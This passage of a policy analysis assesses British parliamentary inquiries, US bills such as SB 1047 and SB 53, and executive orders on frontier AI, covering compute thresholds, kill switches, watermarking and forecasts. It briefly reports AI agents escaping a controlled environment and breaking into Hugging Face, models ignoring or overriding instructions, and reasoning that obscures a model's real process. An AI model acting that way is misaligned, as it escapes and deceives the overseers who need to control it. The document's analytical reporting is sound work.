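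## Parliamentary inquiries and legislatures' own technical advisers

British select committees question witnesses much as congressional committees do, but they usually end an inquiry with a written report that the members have agreed. A report is better evidence than a hearing of what the committee as a group believed, because the members commit to findings that anyone can check later. It is weaker evidence of what each member understood, since staff normally draft the text and a member can approve a paragraph without understanding it.

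The most useful report for this purpose is *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's 13 members, who sit in Parliament's unelected upper chamber, heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Three staff worked on the inquiry, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was the specialist adviser. At least one member, Lord Kamall, could explain the technology without their help. He had studied engineering, and when the Lords debated the report that November, he went back to "first principles" to describe how language models work (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

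The committee looked three years ahead from February 2024, so most of its forecasts run to February 2027. Later British evidence includes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's appearance on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

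| The Lords committee in February 2024 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models struggle with tasks of many steps; some improvement within three years is highly likely | METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours |
| Open models are unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years | In June 2026 a witness told Congress that open-weight models were a couple of months behind |
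| Developers may automate some of the work of building models | AISI wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this is accelerating |
| Models might make biological weapons easier to produce, though attackers would still need expertise and probably sophisticated facilities | Hong's trial found no clear benefit for beginners; Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers |

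None of these judgements was wrong about the direction of progress. But a minister who read in 2024 that "some improvements" were likely would hardly have expected models to advance from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take many hours.

### The Lords on catastrophe and extinction

The committee followed the government's National Risk Register in defining a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or damage in the tens of billions of pounds. It judged that AI was not likely to cause one in Britain within three years, but that nobody could rule it out. By early December 2026 no publicly known event involving AI had come near that level. In the week before Burnham's appearance, for example, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but there was no evidence that they took personal data, and benefit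 payments continued.

The forecast will probably prove correct, but this is a weak test of it because the committee gave no percentages. "Not likely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and three years without a disaster is consistent with either.

A worse problem is that the committee treated a capability and the damage it might do as a single risk. The catastrophic risks it described included AI agents that would move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated hacks. It wrote that research suggested such agents did not yet exist, though sudden leaps were possible. OpenAI's agents showed this capability in July 2026, within the three years, when they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the break-in was not a catastrophe. A reader told that a catastrophe was unlikely before 2027 could easily have concluded that the capability was unlikely too.

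The committee was more confident in its forecasts about existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life. It was "almost certain" that no such disaster would happen within three years and thought it "highly likely" that none would within a decade. The three-year period ends in two months, but a correct forecast would be weak evidence that the committee understood the question, because anyone alive to check a forecast of human survival will find that it was correct. The committee's reasons for the forecast are better evidence of its understanding.

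Those reasons were defensible at the time. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, who had also testified to the Senate in 2023, said that current systems could not make and carry out long-term plans, which they would seem to need in order to overcome human resistance. Some surveys of people in the industry put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%. If that figure was right, a disaster that depended on even more capable AI had to be less likely. But Russell also told the committee that he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix the shortcomings. His evidence supported the three-year forecast much better than the ten-year one.

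Both reasons for the committee's ten-year forecast have since weakened. Models now complete far longer tasks, although METR's tasks don't test anything like resisting human control. Metaculus forecasters and the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put the median arrival of AGI in 2032, within the committee's decade, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put it well outside. The forecast may still be right, but a committee repeating it today would need new reasons.

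The committee also used stronger language in its summary than in its chapter on risk. In the chapter, members called existential risk a remote possibility whose timing experts still debated. In the summary, which a busy minister is more likely to read, they called wider concerns about it "exaggerated" and said that these must not distract policymakers. Members also worried that large AI companies might use talk of catastrophe to win rules that shut out competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but one of the witnesses who pressed it was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with its own interest in light regulation.

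Concern about existential risk has so far grown at the top of the British government, although the members hoped it would decline as people came to understand the technology. Burnham told MPs that AI which builds better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI warned in its letter that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that it was highly uncertain.

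The committee was more reliable about what it did not know. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe like those for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to publish indicators as an immediate priority. This was probably more useful to readers in government than the forecasts.

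### What the later inquiries added

The Lords committee expected catastrophe to come mainly from deploying a powerful model without enough safeguards, but the models in the incidents of summer 2026 were still being tested. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled environment, while Anthropic's reached the internet because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other. Rules that apply only from release would not have covered either incident.

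Commons committees had already noticed how little the government could do before AI models were released. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), in August 2023 and its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024, five weeks before a general election. Members still thought it right to leave AI to the existing sector regulators, according to the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first of the twelve challenges they set for the next government was bias in training data, a problem familiar from older and narrower AI systems.

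Developers had agreed at an international summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. The committee's most important finding, reported in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, was that the institute had still failed to get access to some developers' models. Rowe adds that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the members feared that the institute might go on having trouble without legal powers. The Lords had reached much the same view three months earlier, when they called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

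The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses, reported on 14 September 2026. Most of its report deals with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, 2026). These are harms to individuals, and most of them do not depend on models improving. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee also dealt with loss of control, including models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and cited July's OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The incident supports that claim only if someone had told the agents to stay out. The committee had about two months to consider the incident before reporting, which is quick for a parliamentary inquiry.

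The members were interested in the subject before that summer. At one hearing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people will not be able to control superintelligence. In February 2026, members asked the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft about existential risk, among other topics, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

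The human rights committee proposed banning the development of very powerful systems, including AGI and superintelligence, with the details to be settled after a public consultation. In the same month its chair, the MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban superintelligence. His colleagues from other parties agreed to the report, so it cannot be only his opinion. Still, outsiders can't easily tell how much the proposal was based on the evidence the committee heard and how much on its chair's existing views.

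In November 2026 the Commons business committee went furthest in focusing on the period before models are released. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak controls on training, testing, containment and the use of models inside the companies that build them. It wanted a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee pointed out that the companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

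By then British parliamentarians had been reporting the same weakness for almost three years. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* says that developers still dealt with AISI voluntarily and that the institute had no statutory power. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments, though the group gave evidence and wants the bill. Ministers must have known about the problem, since Parliament had told them about it in 2024, but they may have had good reasons to wait, such as a fear of driving companies away.

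### Advisers on the payroll

The Lords committee hired Wooldridge for a single inquiry, whereas the US Congress had a permanent body from 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It wrote about 750 reports, or about 33 a year. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how the OTA worked. The heads of congressional committees requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could see a summary. Some studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

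Congress abolished the OTA during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government, when the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for rebuilding it, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million and would have to suit a Congress whose committees matter less than they did. The OTA closed 27 years before ChatGPT came out, so its record cannot show how well it would have explained frontier AI, but a board balanced between the parties would have made it harder for either to dismiss the findings as propaganda.

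The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over part of the job in 2019, when it set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Unlike most witnesses at a hearing, GAO's staff can investigate questions themselves. Their chatbot tests, for example, gave Senator Hassan independent evidence of how well the companies' safeguards worked.

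Germany's parliament kept its technology assessment office, which Transformer credits with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. At about the same time, US senators were learning some of the same material from the head of OpenAI at the Senate's first "Oversight of A.I." hearing. The study shows that the office worked quickly, but not how many members of the Bundestag read it or whether their debates improved.

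Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for members of both Houses. Although POST was set up decades before ChatGPT, fewer than a quarter of the MPs in YouGov's 2023 poll felt they understood AI's implications. The poll did not assess POST's work, but it suggests that a long-standing advisory office does not ensure that most members feel informed about a new technology.

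### Fellows and who pays for them

Without an OTA, Congress gets much of its technical help from fellowships. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists in new technologies to Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, instead trains conservative staff who already work in government. Its director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, says aides come to him with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI".

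Critics object that many of these programmes have links to the technology industry. The Lords committee shared this concern and noted reports that big technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff working on AI policy. Fellows from similar backgrounds may call the same experts and worry about the same risks, so that members hear the same view from several offices and mistake it for independent agreement. This is probably a greater danger than a fellow taking orders from a funder. Transformer gives no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit a funder, so the criticism rests on the motive and opportunity for such influence.

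Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, particularly when they persuade technical people to stay in government. He asks why Congress, which sets its own budget, depends on private money for expertise it could hire itself. One reason is that voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff. Another is that Congress cannot match the pay AI companies offer. Kosar accepts that an in-house office would not attract people at the cutting edge, but argues that its staff would know far more than the average legislator.

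### Does in-house advice improve debate?

There is very little evidence that legislatures with their own technical advisers discuss AI better. Only a few countries can be compared, and nobody has scored their debates on a common scale. Their systems also differ. In Britain and Germany, civil servants working for ministers do much of the work on new laws, whereas Congress has to write its own and so needs more in-house expertise. Even if legislatures with advisers do discuss AI better, the advisers may not be the reason, because a legislature that already respects technical advice is more likely to pay for it.

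The nearest thing to statistical evidence is the Schiffs' finding that offices in better-resourced state legislatures engaged more with material about AI, but other differences between the states may explain this. A fairer test would give technical advisers to a randomly chosen half of a legislature's committees for a year, then have graders score members' questions without knowing which committees had an adviser. This would cost little compared with a new OTA.

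Advice can also reach legislators through the government, as it did at Burnham's appearance in November. He admitted he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and credited the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with raising "everyone's understanding" far above where it had been a few months before. The Associated Press' figures imply that AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, nearly twice what the OTA cost in today's money, but AISI reports to ministers. The MPs on the Liaison Committee heard the passages of its letter that the Prime Minister chose to read. An adviser of their own could have given them the whole assessment and told them which parts to doubt.

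## Technical errors in bills and debates

Bills show what their drafters assumed, but they show less about what the members who vote on them understand. Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 1047, the best-known American bill on frontier AI. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, according to a staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), but that vote doesn't show that the 32 senators could have explained the bill's definitions.

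SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test whether a model could cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and keep the ability to shut it down. The legislature passed the final text in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and two federal drafts reused much of the Californian wording in the summer of 2026. Transformer reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. The few prominent texts described here are not a representative sample, and they probably had better technical help than most.

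Five technical assumptions recur in such bills or in the arguments about them: that training compute measures danger, that a developer can switch off a model people have downloaded, that watermarks reliably identify AI output, that developers can fully explain a model's decisions, and that a legal definition can separate AI from ordinary software.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

The European Union's AI Act, whose first draft left out general-purpose models, now presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The American texts draw the line at 10^26, ten times higher. A common approximation for the compute C that training takes is:

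C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the work done per token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

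C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is well above the European threshold but reaches only a little over a third of the American one, so the EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, while SB 1047 would not have covered it.

The Assembly staff wrote that SB 1047 rested on the notion that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". Compute is a reasonable guide to which models are most capable at a given moment, but developers keep learning to get more from the same amount. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year (estimates of the rate vary). A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need, two years later:

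10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute, far below the American threshold. Six months later, a model that dangerous would fall below the European threshold too.

SB 1047's second number, the threshold for fine-tuning, was even weaker. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Under the June 2024 text, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned model unless whoever fine-tuned it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Assembly staff doubted that the developer could answer for all fine-tuning below that threshold. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training text at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. On those figures, fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour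 with one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used. That change may be enough to remove a safeguard, even if it does not give the model a new dangerous ability. The committee kept the threshold and proposed letting a state agency revise it from 2027.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mistakenly defines one type of "covered model derivative" as a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, which is the case that worried people most. The drafters probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense. Another clause, on copies combined with other software, would have covered many of the excluded copies.

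Compute thresholds are easier to defend as a way of deciding who has to test. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders have some chance of checking it. The Assembly staff also knew the threshold's limits, since they thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause the harms in the bill and accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless.

An early version of SB 1047 partly addressed this problem. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, the bill also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one above the compute threshold. That test would have caught efficient models trained with less compute, but the bill no longer included it by June. There were reasons to drop it, since a developer can't know a model's scores before training it and benchmarks become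 less useful over time.

The early drafts also exempted developers from many duties if they could rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this "impossible" because a developer has to train a model in order to test it. The word was too strong, since developers can make forecasts from smaller models, but the fault was real because a forecast is poor grounds for an exemption. The Assembly committee called the arrangement confusing and removed it.

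### What later texts did with the threshold

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June as a discussion draft to collect comments. Their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed on 23 July and was referred to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

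| Text | Models covered |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar benchmark performance |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP costing over $100 million; or fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing over $10 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | General-purpose models with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
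| RAISE Act as first signed, December 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP costing over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | General-purpose models with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | As in SB 53, but only for developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | As in SB 53 |

SB 53 improved on SB 1047 by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the compute total, because developers now get much of a model's ability from those later stages. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models the threshold misses, from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027,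 and every year after that, whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

New York seems to have dropped a good provision when it amended the RAISE Act. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version the governor first signed also covered models distilled from larger ones. Distillation is one of the main ways to get strong abilities with little compute. The final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the definition given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions only the 10^26 test. The change gave companies a single standard for both states but made the rule technically worse. By June 2026, the chairman of a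 House subcommittee was warning that foreign developers could copy American models through distillation.

The federal bills differ most in who may change the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official change the threshold by regulation, but only to "increase" it. The official would have to aim for a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, which the official could not do. In the worked example, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering the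 same capability.

This is probably the clearest technical error in the 2026 drafts, though it is partly excusable. Cheaper hardware brings more small firms above the 10^26 threshold each year, and the sponsors may have wanted to spare them without letting officials extend the law to new firms. Congress could still lower the threshold itself.

### Switching off a model after release

Stuart Russell recommended a kill switch to the Senate in July 2023, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis uses the same term for SB 1047's early requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A company can stop a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because the download is a file of numbers that works without any connection to the company. The developer could add a program that waits for a stop signal, but anyone with the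 file can run the model using different software.

The bill text before the Assembly committee in June 2024 defined a full shutdown badly. The term covered stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on machines belonging to the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". A cloud company running a downloaded copy seems to fit that description, though the developer has no control over its machines. Another sentence exempted models that people had received under certain licences. The drafters apparently meant open licences, so they knew of the problem, but the exemption was hard to interpret, as the Chamber of Commerce said.

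The committee limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controls and allowed the shutdown to work through the hardware. Staff assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The wording still defined a full shutdown as stopping training, the model or its derivatives, so halting training would have been enough even if the finished model kept running. The August text required developers to be able to stop all three, but covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

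Critics who said that SB 1047 demanded the impossible had a point about the June wording but were wrong about the bill that passed. The final text banned developers from releasing a model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is technically coherent because developers lose control of a model once they release it.

SB 53 does not require a kill switch. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have mandated both a kill switch and outside audits. SB 53 left out the audits too, so its drafters may have just wanted a lighter law, and the missing kill switch is weak evidence that they had learned anything about open weights. Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an emergency power to restrict a model, but that power still could not reach copies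 on private machines abroad.

### Watermarks and the origin of AI output

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that a detector can find it. When Sam Altman suggested labels for AI-generated images in May 2023, Senator Hirono did not address whether they would work in her reply. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could attribute a model's actions to that model. For text or images found online, attribution would depend largely on some kind of mark.

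To add a simple text watermark, the developer secretly divides the model's vocabulary into two halves and makes the model choose words from one half slightly more often. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 will come from that half, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a 200-word text has 140, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in ten million, so one can be very confident that the text is watermarked.

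If someone runs the text through another program that replaces half of the words, the expected number from the preferred half falls to 120. Ordinary writing reaches that level about once in 350 texts, so a university that treated 120 as proof would wrongly accuse about 28 of every 10,000 honest students. If it required 140, it would miss nearly all of the rewritten essays.

The absence of a watermark proves even less, because the text may come from a model that doesn't add one, and anyone running an open-weight model can usually remove the step that does. Watermarks still help identify AI output when users don't try to hide it, and most users may not. A legislator who wants watermarks for that purpose is not mistaken.

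The bills are fairly careful about watermarking and tracing digital content. SB 1047's preamble cites an existing California law that requires officials to investigate the "feasibility of, and obstacles to," technologies for tracing where digital content came from. The Great American AI Act would direct a federal centre to develop tools and voluntary guidelines on several subjects, including watermarking, and to evaluate detection software. These provisions suggest that the drafters did not consider the problem solved.

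### Explaining a model's decision

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), which the Assembly staff quoted at length, said Americans should be able to find out how and why an automated system reached a result that affects them. It also said developers should provide clear and timely explanations.

Decisions made by simple software are easy to explain. If a lender's program subtracts 20 points for each missed payment and rejects anyone below 600, the applicant can see exactly why the lender refused the loan. A frontier model has no such list of rules. A developer can record every multiplication behind an answer, but an applicant couldn't learn the reason for a refusal from a record of trillions of operations. Researchers can identify some of the patterns inside a model and test what happens when they change them, but nobody can yet give a complete and verified account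 of why a frontier model gave one answer rather than another.

When asked for its reasons, a model may give ones that differ from the process that produced its answer. Marius Hobbhahn testified in September 2026 that an OpenAI model reasoned partly in something other than English, which makes even written reasoning a less dependable guide to that process.

The Blueprint was a set of principles without legal force, and it mostly concerned decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and benefits. A useful explanation of such a decision can leave out most of the computation. An agency can tell people what information it used, which legal test it applied and how to appeal. A legislator may also want to bar any system from being used for these decisions unless its operator can explain them fully. That would rule out today's large language models, perhaps deliberately, and would show a better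 grasp of the technology than requiring developers to explain those models.

The June 2026 federal draft is more accurate. It defines AI interpretability as "the degree to which humans are able to accurately understand, explain, and evaluate" how a model works, including how well they can find the causes of deceptive behaviour. Its drafters understood that explanation comes in degrees and that more research is needed, and they listed interpretability research among the centre's purposes.

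### Separating AI from ordinary software

The Assembly staff wrote in 2024 that "AI is not fundamentally different from other computer functions" and that "its novelty lies in its application." The first claim is true in that a neural network does ordinary arithmetic on ordinary chips. But it leaves out the difference that matters most for safety, which is that programmers do not write the rules a trained model follows. Representative Moran explained this better in 2025. The staff added that AI, unlike normal computer functions, can do tasks that people normally perform, but calculators and word processors took over such tasks long ago.

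SB 1047 and SB 53 both define AI as a machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This clearly includes ChatGPT, arguably a spam filter, and perhaps a spreadsheet that fits a trend to last year's sales. The federal draft of June 2026 defines an "AI model" more mathematically, as a set of numbers, calculated by machine learning, that turn input data into predictions. That definition is accurate, but it also covers a straight line fitted to house prices, which has two such numbers rather than hundreds of billions.

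No wording is likely to remove the problem, because there is no sharp technical boundary between statistics, machine learning and AI. The Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, as saying that a definition has to be broad enough to survive new technology and narrow enough for companies to know whether the law applies to them. The staff then set out several existing definitions, including one from a 2020 federal law that covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act used that definition again in 2026. It doesn't obviously cover systems that produce essays and pictures, although an engineer could reply that a language model writes an essay by predicting one token after another.

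A broad definition of AI does little harm in frontier bills, because drafters add further conditions. SB 53 covers only a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had no condition about generality, so it would have covered a very large model that only predicted the weather. The compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, but it is very good at excluding ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Bills about AI in hiring or housing usually have no such threshold, so whether an employer's spreadsheet is illegal under them depends on the definition alone.

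### Judgements that are not technical errors

The Chamber of Commerce's objections to SB 1047 included technical, textual and policy claims. Its technical argument about testing a model before training it was largely correct. Its claim that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" was an interpretation of the bill that went beyond the text. Its position that liability should rest with the user who intended harm was a view about fairness and incentives, so facts about neural networks could not refute it.

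Some disputes that look technical are partly about definitions. Assembly staff insisted that SB 1047 created no state licensing regime, but the June text would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. An opponent could reasonably have called that certificate a licence. The August text replaced this requirement with a yearly audit.

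Drafters must also choose which events count. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would not have qualified under that clause. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", so the narrowing was deliberate. Both federal drafts count loss of control even when nobody is injured, which could provide earlier warnings but also produce more trivial reports.

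Jacobson and colleagues observe that preferences about policy tools can reflect long-standing commitments, such as views on the size of government or how far to trust the market. Two legislators could agree on every technical fact above and still disagree about whether to regulate models in general or leave each industry to its own regulator.

The argument that a race with China rules out regulation is also a disputed judgement. It combines forecasts, such as Joni Ernst's that China would not pause if America did, with a view about how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead. Some of the claims people use to support it can still be wrong. It would be false to say that China has no rules on AI, since its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. It would also be false to say that SB 53 bans the training of large models, because the law mainly requires developers to publish their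 safety plans, follow them and report incidents. Correcting these errors would not settle whether even those duties would hurt America's position in the race more than their benefits justify.

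## What the US executive branch has said and ordered

A president can sign an order within weeks of learning something new, while a bill may take years to pass, so executive directives are a closer record of what a government assumed about AI on a given date. Staff write directives as well as bills, and much of the text only states what the president wants. But when officials tell an agency to test for a danger, somebody in the government must think the danger is possible. And when an administration reverses its own policy, a change of belief is a more likely explanation than when a new president reverses it.

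### Biden's directives

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their training runs and safety tests. The term meant large, general models that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that could easily be modified to be good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets, and evading human control through deception. Until officials wrote a better technical test, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

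No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations at the time, and GPT-4's time horizon was a few minutes, so the drafters were thinking about future systems. Their second example describes well what Claude Mythos Preview could do in April 2026, and the third is fairly close to what happened when OpenAI's agents escaped that July. The first is still unproven for beginners. However, the order gave no dates, and a long enough list of dangers will include some that occur. The order is therefore better evidence that officials knew what worried researchers than that they could predict when those dangers would arise.

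Biden went further in his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. He asked the US AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. Officials wanted this last test when the best models' time horizon was still under an hour. Biden also gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Both tasks were due after he left office.

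Ben Buchanan described what officials expected in his interview with Ezra Klein in March 2025. He disliked the term AGI, but thought systems that fit it would arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. That presidency ends in January 2029, so it is too early to judge the forecast. His date is about four years earlier than the median the security practitioners gave in 2026. When Klein pressed him on how the government had prepared for the effects on workers, Buchanan had few concrete plans to describe. Either officials were less sure at the time than Buchanan sounded afterwards, or they believed the forecast but did little to plan for the consequences.

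### A new president and the same models

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July and the models had not changed overnight, so the cause was plainly the change of administration rather than new evidence. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes incorrectly that it told them to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

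Some of the old concerns survived in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Most of the plan is about winning a race with China by removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also says that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it tells CAISI, the successor to Biden's testing institute, to evaluate frontier models for them. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The forecast about cyberattacks was good, since Anthropic disclosed Mythos within nine months.

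David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was more dismissive in public. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he posted that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong to predict a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, Sacks wrote, the leading models had similar scores and their developers kept overtaking one another.

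Sacks was right about the clustering, and it has largely continued, with even open-weight models reportedly close behind by June 2026. But he declared the take-off forecast wrong before its date had come. Its best-known version, from Kokotajlo's group, put the take-off in 2027. Competitors can also stay close together while all of them progress quickly. Time horizons rose from under four hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours within about seven months, and METR later concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. These findings make his August 2025 dismissal of a take-off look premature, though neither establishes that one is coming.

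Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, described the policy more fully to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). His three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He also said that the Genesis Mission, a programme that combines federal data and supercomputers, would help scientists automate the design of experiments and speed up simulations. That was a modest claim about AI for January 2026, when METR was about to publish a time horizon of more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

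Kratsios had reasons for light regulation that don't depend on a low opinion of the models. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Kratsios argued that a patchwork of such laws helps the largest companies, because they can best afford to comply. This argument is respectable, and it would hold however far away AGI was. The administration's record on maintaining its own expertise is harder to defend. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the 2026 budget cut $325 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.

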